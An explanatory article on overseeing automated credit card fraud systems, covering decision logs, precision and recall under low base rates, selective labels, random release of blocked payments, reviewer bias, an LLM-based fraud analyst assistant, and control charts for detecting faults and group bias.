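# Overseeing an automatic credit card fraud system with logs, error rates and fairness metrics

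## How a card fraud system decides and what its overseers can see

Most card fraud is the use of a payment card or its number by someone other than its owner. Banks that issue cards run software that examines each attempted payment, estimates how likely it is to be fraudulent, and approves or refuses it, usually within seconds. The software approves some fraudulent payments and refuses some made by the card's owner. Bank staff cannot step in before these errors happen, so they oversee the system afterwards by examining its records, its refusal and error rates, individual cases, and differences between groups of customers. How much they can find out depends on how the system reaches a decision and what it records at the time.

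### From the terminal to the bank's answer

Suppose a woman from Lyon buys headphones for €180 in a shop in Montreal. The shop's terminal sends a request to the bank that gave her the card (the issuing bank) and waits for approval, which is called authorisation. *Credit card fraud detection system*, a chapter of the online textbook Fraud Detection Handbook, describes five layers of control: the terminal, blocking rules, scoring rules, a statistical model and human investigators. In this design, only the terminal and the blocking rules act before authorisation.

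The terminal layer makes conventional checks against the issuing bank's server within a few milliseconds. It checks the number of attempts, whether the card is active, the balance, the spending limit and, if the card has a chip, the PIN. A request that fails any of these checks goes no further. A refusal for an empty account doesn't indicate whether the request was fraudulent, so anyone counting the fraud system's blocks has to exclude such refusals.

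Blocking rules come next. These are if-then statements that investigators write by hand, such as a rule to refuse any internet payment made through an unsecured website. They use only the information in the payment request, not the cardholder's history. They have to be very precise because they refuse the payment immediately, though they leave the card active.

After a payment passes both layers and is authorised, the system adds the card's history to the data: average spending, the number of payments that day and the place of the last purchase. Scoring rules then use this data to calculate a fraud score. In the Handbook's example, a rule gives a score of 0.95 when the previous payment took place on a different continent less than an hour before. That rule could give a legitimate payment a high score. If the woman's French streaming subscription renewed 40 minutes before she reached the till,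 and the system counted the renewal as a purchase in France, the headphones she bought on holiday would get a score of 0.95.

The model runs alongside the scoring rules. It is a classifier that the bank has trained on past payments with known outcomes. It estimates the probability of fraud from many features and can pick up patterns that no investigator has thought of. However, investigators cannot read its reasoning or edit the model by hand. A high score from the rules or the model can lead the bank to suspend the card.

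In this layout the score comes too late to stop the payment that produced it, and can only save the later ones. Not every bank works that way. Nesvijevskaia, Ouillade and colleagues (2021), in *The accuracy versus interpretability trade-off in fraud detection model*, describe an automatic alerting step that suspends or releases the operation itself, and they review machine learning models as a replacement for, or an addition to, the fixed rules that usually run it. Where the score comes before the answer, the bank has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system blocks the payment. With a threshold of 0.90, the headphones stay in the shop. (A block, here and in what follows, is the system's refusal of a payment; the industry also says decline. Suspending a card is a separate and heavier step, since it stops every later payment as well.)

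The investigators come last and work offline. They open the alert in a case management tool, see the transaction with its scores, call the cardholder, and label the payment fraudulent or legitimate. The label is then used to train the system. When they find a compromised card, they usually check its other recent payments too, so one detected fraud can yield several labels. They can handle only a few alerts a day, and the Fraud Detection Handbook warns that they may start to ignore alerts if too many are false. For the highest scores, some newer systems skip the investigators and text the cardholder directly. This is quicker, but customers may lose trust if it happens too often.

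### Why nobody approves each payment

There are too many card payments for people to review each one. Banque de France's *Payments statistics* reports 83.5 billion non-cash payments in the euro area in the second half of 2025, 57% of them by card. That is about 47.6 billion card payments in six months, or an average of some 3,000 a second. Reviewing just one million of them, at one minute each, would take one person roughly ten years of full-time work.

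More staff would not make it possible to check each payment before it is approved, because a person needs at least a few seconds to read a case and the shop needs an answer sooner than that. A bank could still put an employee in front of a screen and call them the approver. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn against this sort of arrangement, in which people are responsible for preventing harm without the means to prevent it, and the organisation gets an illusion of control.

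Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening to reduce its risks, and they separate it into three layers. In real-time oversight, people watch single outputs and halt or override them before they do harm. In systemic oversight, they look for problems such as drift (a change over time in the payments or in the model's behaviour that makes earlier validation unreliable), often in aggregate data gathered over days or weeks, and respond by recalibrating, redesigning or retraining the system. In compliance oversight, they enforce legal and contractual duties. Gaube and colleagues tried the framework on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, but not on payments, which it fits imperfectly.

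Card payments get almost no real-time oversight. Staff can withdraw a misfiring rule within the hour, but they cannot overrule the decision on the headphones before the shop receives it. Investigators examine single decisions, as a real-time overseer would, but only after those decisions have taken effect, so their work is retrospective review. They can restore a card and stop the next theft, but they cannot undo a wrongly declined payment at the till.

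The remaining ways to oversee the system are mostly reviewing individual cases and reviewing totals, and a bank needs both. An investigator who opens the Montreal payment can discover that a subscription renewal set off the continent rule, but cannot tell from that one case whether the same thing happens to five customers a day or five thousand. A chart of blocks per day for cardholders abroad would show the scale of the problem and perhaps when it began, but not its cause. A sensible routine is for reviewers to alternate between the two, using jumps in the chart to choose which cases to pull and strange cases to decide what new counts to make.

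### What the log has to hold

Both kinds of work use the log, where the system records every decision. A reviewer can reconstruct a decision only if the log contains the items below. The example entries are for the invented Montreal payment, in a system that scores a payment before responding to it.

| Field | Entry | What a reviewer can find out from it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 15:42:07 | Which payments came before this one, and whether the block fell just after a software release |
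| Inputs as they stood | €180; shop in Montreal; previous payment 40 minutes earlier, France | Which data the system worked from |
| Model and rule versions | Model 8.2, rule set 311 | Which other payments went through the same version, and whether today's version would give the same answer |
| Score | 0.95 | How suspicious the payment looked |
| Threshold | 0.90 | Whether the bank's choice of cut-off, as well as the score, led to the block |
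| Action | Payment blocked, card suspended | What the customer went through, and which layer was responsible |
| Later label and its source | Legitimate; cardholder's reply by text message | Whether the block was right, and how far to trust that finding |
| Reversal | Card restored at 17:20 | How long the error lasted: here, 98 minutes |

The inputs are the log field that a bank can most easily get wrong, because values such as average spending and the place of the last purchase change with every payment. A reviewer who looks them up a month later will get figures that include another month of purchases, and may conclude that the score makes no sense. The log therefore has to keep the values as they were at 15:42:07. With those values and the right version of the software, the reviewer can rerun the payment without the subscription renewal and see whether the score drops. This test is conclusive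 for a rule but only a partial explanation for a model, since a different input might have lowered the score just as far. Even a partial explanation is much more useful than the score of 0.95 alone, which would not meet the needs of customers or investigators. Nesvijevskaia and colleagues note that customers whose payments the bank has wrongly suspended ask for explanations, and that investigators need interpretable information to justify what they do.

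Storing the threshold with each decision is useful because the threshold can change, even if it stays the same for thousands of payments in a row. Suppose the bank had lowered it from 0.97 to 0.90 two days before the customer tried to buy her headphones. A week earlier, the same rule and model would have approved the payment, with no difference in her behaviour. If the log held scores but no thresholds, the reviewer would look for a fault in the model.

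The label needs a source and a date because labels differ in quality and arrive late. A cardholder's reply within minutes is fairly good evidence. A chargeback, the reversal of a card payment after the cardholder disputes it, comes only after somebody has noticed the charge and complained. Until then, an approved payment counts as legitimate by default. Nesvijevskaia and colleagues point out that some fraud is never discovered, so a "fraudulent" label deserves more confidence than a "legitimate" one. Many blocked payments never get a label, because a payment that did not go through cannot lead to a dispute. Disputes also usually arrive through a different department and database, so nobody can match the outcome to the decision unless both records carry the same payment number.

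A log does not stop the system from wrongly blocking a payment. According to Gaube and colleagues, successful monitoring requires, among other things, that overseers have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they also need the authority and a workable way to do so. A log meets only the first of these conditions. For example, it could accurately record the continent rule wrongly blocking 400 travellers over a weekend, but that would not help them if nobody read it until Monday.

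### Four outcomes and the rates that follow from them

Every payment ends in one of four ways. The system either blocks a fraudulent payment (a true positive) or approves it (a false negative). It either approves a legitimate payment (a true negative) or blocks it (a false positive, which the industry also calls a false decline). For example, a bank might receive 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and use a system that catches 70% of the fraud and wrongly blocks 0.2% of the legitimate payments.

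| | Blocked | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Legitimate | 1,998 | 997,002 | 999,000 |
| Total | 2,698 | 997,302 | 1,000,000 |

Overseers calculate each of their rates by dividing one number in this table by another, and most confusion about these rates comes from the denominator.

The base rate is the share of attempted payments that are fraudulent (1,000 out of 1,000,000, or 0.1%). The block rate is the share of attempted payments that the system blocked (2,698 out of 1,000,000, or 0.27%). It is the only rate here that the bank can calculate immediately, because it needs no labels. Recall is the share of fraudulent payments that the system blocked (700 out of 1,000, or 70%). The false positive rate is the share of legitimate payments that the system blocked (1,998 out of 999,000, or 0.2%). Precision is the share of blocked payments that were fraudulent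 (700 out of 2,698, or 26%).

So a system with a false positive rate of only 0.2% is wrong about three of every four payments it blocks. The 0.2% applies to legitimate payments, which outnumber frauds 999 to 1, so the system blocks more legitimate payments than frauds. Precision therefore depends on how common fraud is, as well as on how good the system is. If only 150 of the million payments were fraudulent, the same model with the same recall and false positive rate would block 105 frauds and about 2,000 legitimate payments, and its precision would fall to 5%.

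At these rates, a reviewer who opens ten blocked payments at random should expect about seven to be legitimate, even when the system is working normally. Reviewers can't tell from the cases alone whether the bank should accept those rates.

Part of that question is where to set the threshold. If the bank raises it, the system blocks fewer payments, both honest and fraudulent. If the false positive rate halves to 0.1% and recall slips to 60%, the bank turns away 999 fewer honest customers but lets 100 more frauds through, and precision rises to about 38%. Banks would differ on whether to accept that trade. They can't decide from the rates in the table alone, because the answer depends on what a refused customer costs compared with a theft.

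Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is close to useless here, though most people would use it first. The system in the example is right 997,702 times in a million, an accuracy of 99.77%. A system that approved every payment would be right 999,000 times, or 99.9%, so by this measure the bank would do better without its fraud system. Nesvijevskaia and colleagues make the same point with a fraud rate of 3%, at which a model that never detects any fraud is 97% accurate.

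Accuracy also barely changes when the system gets much worse. If the system stopped catching fraud but still blocked 1,998 legitimate payments, accuracy would fall only from 99.77% to 99.70%. If it instead blocked twice as many legitimate payments, accuracy would still be 99.57%. The changes are small because most of the total consists of the 997,002 legitimate payments the system correctly approved. Precision and recall leave those payments out, which is why people who evaluate fraud models prefer them.

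### How the example compares with official figures

One fraud in a thousand attempts is a round figure, and the rate in official statistics is much lower. The European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB) collect fraud data from payment providers across the European Economic Area. Their *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) shows that about 17.06 million of the 111.05 billion payments made in 2024 with cards issued in the area were fraudulent. That is 0.015% by number, or roughly 154 in a million, and the rate by value was 0.033%.

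Both figures are correct, and they differ because the average fraudulent card payment was €76, about twice the average card payment. The base rate in the example is calculated from the number of payments, so 0.015% is the comparable figure.

The rate seems to have stayed at about 0.015%. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus payment fraud losses rise to €3.7m* (2026), a press report on central bank data, gives about nine million fraudulent payments of all types in the euro area in the second half of 2025, 79% of them by card. I divided those card frauds by the 47.6 billion card payments made in the same half-year, which is a rough calculation from rounded figures.

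The average combines very different fraud rates for different types of payment. The EBA and ECB report that in 2024 the fraud rate by number was 0.068% for remote card payments, such as internet purchases, and 0.003% for payments where the card is present. A bank whose customers shop mainly online should therefore expect a higher fraud rate than one whose customers mostly pay in shops, and a single block rate across both channels would not show the difference between them.

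A bigger problem with the comparison is that the official rate counts only fraud that got through. In its *Guidelines on reporting requirements for fraud data under Article 96(6) PSD2* (2018), which cover reporting under the EU's second payment services directive, the EBA tells providers to count only payments they have executed and to leave out fraud they blocked beforehand. The bank in the example would therefore report its 300 missed frauds out of 997,302 approved payments, or 0.030%. That is twice the European average and slightly below France's 0.034%, the highest national rate by number in the 2024 data. By this measure, the example looks plausible for a bank with a fairly heavy fraud problem.

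Nobody can work out a bank's recall from these statistics, because the reported rate would fall whether thieves made half as many attempts or the bank's blocking improved. The 1,998 honest customers do not appear as errors, since the bank never executed their payments.

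## Finding out whether blocked payments were fraud

A bank can count its blocks on the day they happen, but it doesn't yet know how many were wrong. In the example of a million payments, we knew that 700 of the 2,698 blocks stopped fraud and 1,998 stopped honest customers. A real log would show only the total, and the bank would have to find out how many of the blocked payments were fraud.

### Why a block leaves no label

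Suppose the system blocks a €90 payment for shoes. Whether the buyer was a thief using a stolen card number or the card's owner, no charge reaches the owner's statement, so she has nothing to dispute. If she was the buyer, she pays with another card or goes home without the shoes. In both cases, the log entry has a high score, a refusal and an empty label field.

Researchers call this gap selective labels, because the system's decisions determine which payments get a label. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) treats it as a special case of sample selection bias, in which a model's training cases differ systematically from the cases it has to classify.

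In the example, customers eventually dispute 300 approved payments and none of the 2,698 blocked ones. The log is therefore equally consistent with any number of false positives from 0 to 2,698. The false positive rate could be anywhere from 0 to 0.27%, precision from 0 to 100%, and recall from 0 to 90%.

One shortcut is to count every blocked payment as fraud. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) simulates what happens when a bank also trains its next model this way, labeling as fraud both the frauds the old model missed and everything it blocked. With the example's numbers, the new model would learn from 2,998 payments labeled as fraud, two thirds of them made by honest customers.

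Leaving the blocked payments out of the training data causes a different problem, which Manapat describes in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk recorded in 2018 about his work at Stripe, which processes online payments for businesses. In his account, Stripe trains a model on nine months of payments and blocks every payment that scores above 50. A year later it trains a new model with the same features and algorithm, and the new model performs much worse, both in validation and in use. The old model had blocked the most obvious frauds during that year, so the new model's training data contained hardly any of them. Manapat says that changes in fraudsters' methods don't explain such a large drop.

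How many fraud labels a bank loses by blocking payments depends on when it scores them. In the five-layer design, the model scores payments after they have gone through, so the card's owner can still dispute any fraud it spots. The only refused payments without labels are those stopped by the blocking rules or made on suspended cards. If a bank instead scores payments before deciding whether to approve them, it loses the label on every payment that scores above its threshold.

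### Where labels come from

Banks have four main ways to get labels, and each has its own delay and blind spots.

| Source | Delay | Payments it covers | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chargeback | Days to about two months | Approved payments | Misses fraud that nobody notices; includes some disputes over genuine purchases |
| Customer's reply to an alert | Minutes, if the customer answers | Any payment the bank asks about, blocked or approved | Silence, mistakes, messages that reach the thief |
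| Investigator's finding | Minutes to days | A few high-scoring payments | Overlooked fraud; influence of the model's score |
| Random release | As long as a chargeback | A random share of the blocks | Sampling error, plus the errors of chargebacks |

Stripe left 60 days between the last payment it used for training or validation and the day it built the model, so that chargebacks had time to arrive. An overseer also needs to wait before judging how much fraud the system missed, because the most recent weeks will look better than they were. A drop at the end of a chart of missed fraud is usually due to disputes that haven't come in yet.

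Even after 60 days, a cardholder's silence is weak evidence that a payment was legitimate. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) gives a formula for this. If a share η of frauds is never confirmed, the probability that a payment is labelled as fraud is (1 − η) times the probability that it is fraud. With η at 10%, the 300 labelled frauds among the approved payments would imply about 333 actual frauds. The formula assumes that every fraud is equally likely to go unconfirmed, which seems doubtful for cards, since people are more likely to overlook a charge of €4 than one of €400. It also assumes that every confirmed fraud is real, but cardholders sometimes dispute things they bought.

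The customer's reply is the quickest source, and the only one in the table that can label a blocked payment without releasing any money. The bank that issued the card can ask the owner by phone, but an online shop may know only what the buyer typed into a form. Some of the research literature overlooks the customer's reply. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* treats blocked payments as impossible to verify, and *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) says that a blocked payment carries a suspicion but no documented evidence. That is a fair description for an online shop.

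Suppose the bank texts the cardholder after each of the 2,698 blocks and 60% answer. Of these, 1,300 say the payment was theirs and 319 say it wasn't. The other 1,079 don't reply. If all the unanswered cases were fraud, there were 1,300 false positives, and if none were, there were 2,379. The false positive rate is then between 0.13% and 0.24%, a much narrower range than the 0 to 0.27% possible without any replies. The bank shouldn't narrow it further by assuming that the customers who didn't reply resemble those who did, because a customer whose own payment was blocked at a till has a strong reason to reply, while someone whose card number was stolen may take the text for a scam.

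### What the Worldline study found

Investigators' findings also arrive quickly, but they cover very few payments, all selected by the system. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, a 2017 study by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues with the payment processor Worldline, shows how this affects a model. The study used more than 75 million online card payments by European cardholders, about 0.2% of them fraudulent.

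Dal Pozzolo and colleagues replayed the payments day by day. The model ranked each day's payments, and the 100 riskiest cards went to investigators, whose findings could be used for training immediately. Labels for all other payments arrived after seven days in most of the tests and after 15 in others. The researchers trained one model on the investigators' findings and another on the delayed labels, then averaged the two scores. The usual practice was to train a single model on both kinds of label.

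On the 2014–2015 data, each model sent 100 cards a day for checking. About 25 of the pooled model's cards were compromised, compared with about 37 of the averaged model's. The pooled model probably did worse because delayed labels vastly outnumber the investigators' findings, so those findings have little influence on it. The averaged model also picked the riskiest cards better than a comparison model that had correct labels for every recent payment, which no bank could have. The comparison model was better at ranking payments as a whole.

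The riskier a payment looks, the more likely investigators are to check it, so the findings available to an overseer come from an unusual set of payments. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried to correct for this by giving more weight to findings on payments that were less likely to be checked, but the model got worse. The correction mostly reduced the influence of the frauds, because they tended to be the payments most likely to be checked. The same correction did work when they replaced the investigators' cases with payments picked at random from those above €500.

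The study has two limits. It used the labels already in the data as the findings of simulated investigators, so the investigators added no errors of their own. Its model also scored only authorised payments. The study therefore shows how to make better use of late and unbalanced labels, but provides no evidence on whether blocked payments were fraudulent.

### Letting a few suspicious payments through

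To measure false positives without relying on replies, a bank can approve a random sample of all payments above the threshold, which it would normally block, and wait to see which ones the cardholders dispute.

Suppose the bank in the example releases 2% of its 2,698 blocked payments, or about 54. About 14 turn out to be fraudulent and 40 legitimate. Each blocked payment had a 1 in 50 chance of release, so each released payment represents 50 blocked ones, including itself. The 40 legitimate payments therefore give an estimate of 2,000 false positives, close to the true 1,998. The 14 fraudulent payments give an estimate of 700 frauds blocked. The system missed another 300, so its estimated recall is 700 out of 1,000, or 70%.

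The estimate won't always be that accurate, because the lottery might free 33 legitimate payments or 47. The standard deviation of that count is the square root of 1,998 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 6.3. Multiplying this by 50 and then by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 610 either way. The bank can say that it wrongly blocked between 1,390 and 2,610 payments, a false positive rate of 0.14% to 0.26%. The margin for frauds is about 360, so recall could be between 53% and 78%.

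The estimate from releasing blocked payments is no more precise than the one from text messages, and it costs money. But the payments are chosen at random, so customers who don't reply can't bias the sample. Release is clearly better if few customers answer texts. If nearly all answer, a bank could reasonably text everyone and release a much smaller sample to check whether the answers are true.

Stripe first released payments its model would have blocked at a flat rate (Manapat uses 5% in his example). It then made the chance of release fall as the score rises, because a payment that scores 100 is almost certainly fraud and releasing it provides little information. Each released payment has a weight of one divided by its chance of release, so the log has to record that chance along with the decision the model would have made and the decision that took effect.

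Manapat works through a small example with four approved payments. Two scored below 50 and count once each: a legitimate one at 10 and a fraud at 45. The other two scored above 50 but were released at random. One is a fraud with a score of 65 and a release chance of 0.2, so it counts as five payments. The other is legitimate and counts as four. Blocking above 50 would stop nine payments, five of them fraudulent, for a precision of 56%. Recall would be five frauds out of six, or 83%. If Stripe moved the threshold to 62, only the fraud would remain above it, so precision would rise to 100% and recall would stay at 83%. Four payments are too few to set a threshold, but the same calculation works for millions, and a bank can use it to test any number of thresholds or new models on records it already has.

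Very small release probabilities make the estimates unstable. When Stripe first charted its precision and recall over a rolling 90 days, the lines fluctuated sharply. A payment with a 1 in 10,000 chance of release counts as 10,000 payments, so one of them entering or leaving the window could move the whole chart. Repeated attempts are also a problem, because a thief whose payment is refused will often try again at once, and a separate random draw for each attempt would treat one person's retries as independent events. Manapat's solution is to release or block the whole checkout session.

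Weighting can correct for a group of payments with a small chance of selection, but not for a group with no chance, because it never appears in the sample. A bank can easily exclude a group by accident. If the lottery covers payments blocked by the model but not those blocked by hand-written rules, the bank will never learn how many honest customers those rules turn away. Similarly, if the lottery exempts all payments above €1,000, the bank will never learn how many honest purchases above that amount it blocks.

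### Who pays for the experiment

The average fraudulent card payment in Europe in 2024 was €76, so the 14 released frauds would cost about €1,060 per million payments. The true cost could well be higher, because that average covers only fraud that got past the banks' defences. Raising the release rate to 8% would cut the margin of error on false positives from 610 to about 300, but let through 56 frauds instead of 14. Running the 2% lottery for four times as long would narrow the margin of error on the estimated rate by about as much, at the same total cost, provided nothing changed in the meantime.

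But releasing the payments also lets 40 honest customers buy what they wanted. Discussions of release tend to leave out this benefit, and *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* mentions only the high cost of deliberately letting fraud through.

The harder question is who loses money when a payment approved for the experiment turns out to be fraudulent. Manapat suggests a fixed budget, such as $10,000 a month of fraud that the risk team agrees to accept. He also explains that when a cardholder disputes an online purchase, the processor takes the money back from the shop. Unless the processor compensates it, the shop would be paying for an experiment it may not know about. With an issuing bank, the person at risk is the cardholder who doesn't read her statement. Because the bank chose to approve a payment that its own system would have refused, it ought to ask her about the payment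 the same day and cover any loss itself. Asking her also gives the bank the label several weeks sooner.

### Which cases to review

Releasing blocked payments shows how many were fraud. To find out why the system made mistakes, someone has to review individual cases, and how those cases are chosen matters as much as it does in the lottery. The investigators' daily queue is a poor sample because it contains the highest-scoring cases, and so are complaints, because they come from customers with the time and confidence to complain.

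A random sample of blocked payments is a better start. In a sample of 200, a reviewer should expect to find about 52 frauds, with a margin of error of six percentage points on the precision. The reviewer still has to find out whether each payment was fraud, usually by calling the customer. If one rule blocks only a few payments a week, the bank can review all of them and a fraction of those blocked by other rules, as long as it records the fractions and weights the results as it does for released payments.

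Checking even a very small sample can greatly change an estimate of precision. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) tested a detection method that flagged 466 accounts on an online platform. Only 81 were known frauds, an apparent precision of 17%. The researchers then looked at 20 of the 385 unlabelled accounts and judged all 20 fraudulent, which raised the estimate to at least 87%. Their evidence was that the platform had already deactivated those accounts and that its case notes pointed to payment fraud. The sample therefore shows that the method agreed with the platform's staff, who may have relied on similar signals.

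The bank also needs to sample approved payments, because reviewing blocked ones can reveal false positives but not missed frauds, and disputes reveal only the missed frauds that somebody noticed. In the example, only 300 of the 997,302 approved payments are missed frauds, so a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. The bank should therefore concentrate on payments that scored just below the threshold. If 10,000 of those contained 200 of the missed frauds, reviewing 500 would turn up about ten. For frauds with low scores, the bank must mostly wait for disputes.

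In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) proposes letting the system approve or block payments automatically only in score ranges where random audits show an acceptably low error rate. Payments in other ranges go to a person. Deng tested this on historical payments with known labels, so the audits were simulated.

One day's record comes from a set of online payments with much more fraud than the example. Audits of 6,643 low-scoring payments had found 85 frauds, or 1.3%. Allowing for chance, the true rate could have been as high as 1.906%, just under the 2% limit, so the system was allowed to approve such payments. That day it approved 2,777 of them, and 1.5% were fraudulent.

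The audits in that record were 15 days old on average. Deng proves that old labels alone can never guarantee today's error rate, so someone has to assume a limit on how fast it can change. Here that limit had to be very low. If the fraud rate in that range could rise by more than about 0.006 percentage points a day, the evidence would no longer support automatic approval.

More auditing helps only up to a point, because audits take staff time that automation is supposed to save. On the same data, people had to look at 27.0% of payments when the audit rate was 5%, 23.2% when it was 10%, and 37.6% when it was 30%.

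Automatic blocking never qualified on either of Deng's two card datasets, because the audits never provided enough evidence that at most 5% of blocked payments were legitimate. The bank in the example would far exceed that limit, since 74% of the payments it blocks are legitimate. A 5% limit may be too strict for a block that the customer can undo with a text message, but it is one plausible standard, and ordinary practice is far from meeting it.

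This sampling takes time away from catching thieves. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expected investigators to ignore requests to check payments that were probably genuine, because each check would take the place of a risky case. A bank that wants a random sample will probably have to give the work to people whose targets don't depend on how many frauds they catch.

### What the reviewer sees

Investigators see the model's score when they open a case, and some evidence suggests that seeing it makes their judgement worse. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, gave fraud analysts real transactions in three forms: the data alone, the data with the model's score, and the data with the score and an explanation of it. The analysts were slowest but most accurate with the data alone. Adding the score made them faster but much less accurate, and adding an explanation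 restored only part of the lost accuracy.

The sample was half fraud and half legitimate, so random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Real queues have a different mix, so the effect may be larger or smaller there. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) aimed to improve on the experiment by using transactions with middling scores, the ones analysts normally review. However, it used the same analysts, so the two studies cover only one group of people.

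An investigator trying to stop a theft in progress may reasonably give up some accuracy for speed, but someone reviewing payments afterward has no reason to. The reviewer's job is to find the model's mistakes, and seeing a score of 0.95 encourages them to agree with the model. A bank can hide the score and the decision, mix blocked and approved payments in one queue, and show the score only after the reviewer has recorded a finding. This takes extra time but almost nothing else.

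### When a language model does the review

Reviewing by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. Shuster, Zaloof and colleagues (2025), in *FAA Framework*, built a "fraud analyst assistant" on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model then a year old. At each step the assistant plans what to look for, writes and runs code to query the transaction database or draw a chart, and interprets the result. When it has enough evidence, after about seven steps on average, it writes a report. A second agent reads the report and decides whether the payment was fraudulent.

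On 500 payments, half of them fraudulent, the assistant's precision was between 97.6% and 98.8% and its recall between 98.4% and 99.2%. It raised three to six false alarms among the 250 legitimate payments. If it did as well on the 2,698 blocks in the example, it would confirm nearly all of the 700 frauds and wrongly label 24 to 48 of the 1,998 legitimate payments as fraud.

It probably wouldn't do as well on payments that a bank has blocked. Both datasets were synthetic, so the labels came from a simulator and were always right. In one of them, the merchants' names contained the word "fraud", which the researchers had to remove. The legitimate payments were also chosen at random, so most of them looked ordinary, whereas the legitimate payments that a bank blocks are the ones that look like fraud.

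A revised version of the work renames the system FIA and uses it to investigate the payments that a detection model classified with the least confidence, which is closer to the real task. This raised the share of fraud caught from 68.0% to 74.3% on one dataset and from 68.7% to 79.0% on the other, and it cleared some false alarms. This is better evidence than the results on the balanced sample, although the data were still synthetic.

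Whether such a review counts as an independent check depends mostly on what information it uses. A different model may well catch errors in the first model's reasoning, but the assistant reads the same database and doesn't interview customers, which Shuster and colleagues leave to staff. In the Montreal headphones example, if the database lists the streaming renewal as a purchase in France 40 minutes earlier, a language model could easily write a well-written report concluding that someone had cloned the card, though it might notice that the merchant was a streaming service. A phone call to the cardholder would settle the matter either way.

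Shuster and colleagues used a language model to grade the quality of the evidence in the reports. For the revised version, they had no fraud expert of their own, so they used two models from companies other than OpenAI. This reduces the risk that a model will overrate its own output, but it can't show that an experienced investigator would accept the evidence.

A bank could test an automated reviewer on payments that its system would have blocked but that were released, because cardholders' disputes provide the labels. The bank would give the reviewer each file as it stood on the day, without the score, and compare its findings with the disputes that arrived later. At 54 releases per million payments, the example bank would need about four million payments to collect 160 legitimate releases, and would then wait up to 60 days for the last disputes.

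## A simulated fault that the block rate did not show

Case reviews and released payments show how good a system's decisions were over a past period, but they are slow to show that the system has changed. To notice a change, a bank plots its rates daily and sets control limits, which trigger an alarm when a rate crosses them. The block rate is the easiest to plot, but it can fail to show a serious fault.

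### Control limits on the block rate

Even when nothing has changed, chance moves the block rate a little each day. A control chart allows for this with a centre line at the usual rate and a limit on either side. University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart*, a manual page on charts of proportions, places the limits three standard deviations from the centre:

limit = p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the usual proportion and n is the number of cases behind each point on the chart.

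Suppose the example bank receives a million payments every day and normally blocks 2,698 of them, or 0.27%. One standard deviation is about 52 payments, so limits three standard deviations from the normal count are 2,542 and 2,854 blocks, or 0.254% and 0.285%. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a page from a maker of statistical software, gives an average of one false alarm in 370 observations for limits of this width, or about one a year on a daily chart.

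Suppose a software release doubles the false positive rate for 2% of legitimate customers, such as those who have recently moved house. They make about 20,000 payments a day, of which the system used to block 40 wrongly and now blocks 80. The bank's daily total of blocked payments rises from 2,698 to 2,738, a block rate of 0.274%, which does not trigger an alarm.

Eventually, random variation will add enough blocks to the extra 40 to push the day's total over the limit. This has about a 1.3% chance of happening on any given day, so the average wait is around 75 days. By then the system will have blocked about 3,000 more honest payments than it would have without the fault, and the alarm won't show whose payments they were.

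### Why the limits are too narrow in practice

The formula assumes that every payment has the same chance of being blocked and that this chance doesn't depend on what happens to other payments. Neither assumption is true of card payments. If customers shop online more at weekends, the usual block rate might be 0.26% on a Tuesday and 0.29% on a Saturday, and the chart would raise an alarm on more than half of all Saturdays.

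Fraud also comes in waves, because a gang that buys a list of stolen card numbers will try them all within days. If the number of attempted frauds rises from 1,000 to 1,300, a system that catches 70% of them blocks another 210 payments, which brings the total to about 2,900 and over the limit. The amount of fraud has changed, but the system is still doing what the bank wants.

A bank can deal with the weekly cycle by comparing Saturdays with Saturdays. It can also base the limits on the variation it has seen. Kruyt (2023), in *Towards Fair ML*, a master's thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam, describes a standard way to estimate the standard deviation, which is to divide the average difference between consecutive points by 1.128. If the estimate were 100 payments instead of 52, the limits would widen to about 2,400 and 3,000. The bank would get fewer pointless alarms, but 40 extra blocks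 would be even harder to detect.

The bank also has to set its limits using days without the fault. If it starts the chart the week after the faulty release, 2,738 blocks a day will look normal.

### Charts that add up small deviations

An ordinary control chart judges each day separately, so it learns nothing from 30 slightly high days in a row. A cumulative sum chart does. As JMP's *CUSUM and EWMA Control Charts* explains, it uses past data as well as the current point, which makes it better at catching small shifts. Each day, the bank updates a running total:

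new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + today's blocks − usual blocks − allowance)

The allowance is normally half the shift that the bank wants to catch, so for a shift of 40 blocks a day it is 20. Subtracting it each day keeps chance variation from building up in the total. When the system wrongly blocks 40 more payments a day, the total rises by about 20 a day. With the alarm set at 300, the fault is detected in about 15 days instead of 75. By a standard approximation, a false alarm occurs about once every two years, which is about as often as with the upper limit of the ordinary chart.

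That comparison uses the narrow standard deviation of 52. If the true standard deviation were 100, the bank would have to set the alarm threshold above 900 to keep false alarms as rare, and would wait about six weeks for the alarm to go off. The chart also cannot distinguish a fault from a fraud wave. An extra 210 blocks a day from either cause would set it off on the second day.

Kruyt tested whether both kinds of chart, and three other methods, could detect a fraud model starting to treat one age group worse. Each run used 10,000 simulated bank account applications. Younger applicants had a false positive rate of 5% throughout. In the biased runs, the rate for older applicants rose to between 7.5% and 12.5%. The charts plotted the gap between the two groups, with one point for every 50 applications.

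When the older group's rate jumped to 10% halfway through, the cumulative sum chart raised an alarm after the jump in 98% of runs and the ordinary chart in 79%. But when there was no bias, the cumulative sum chart also raised an alarm in 61% of runs (from Kruyt's results table; the text gives 44%) and the ordinary chart in 60%.

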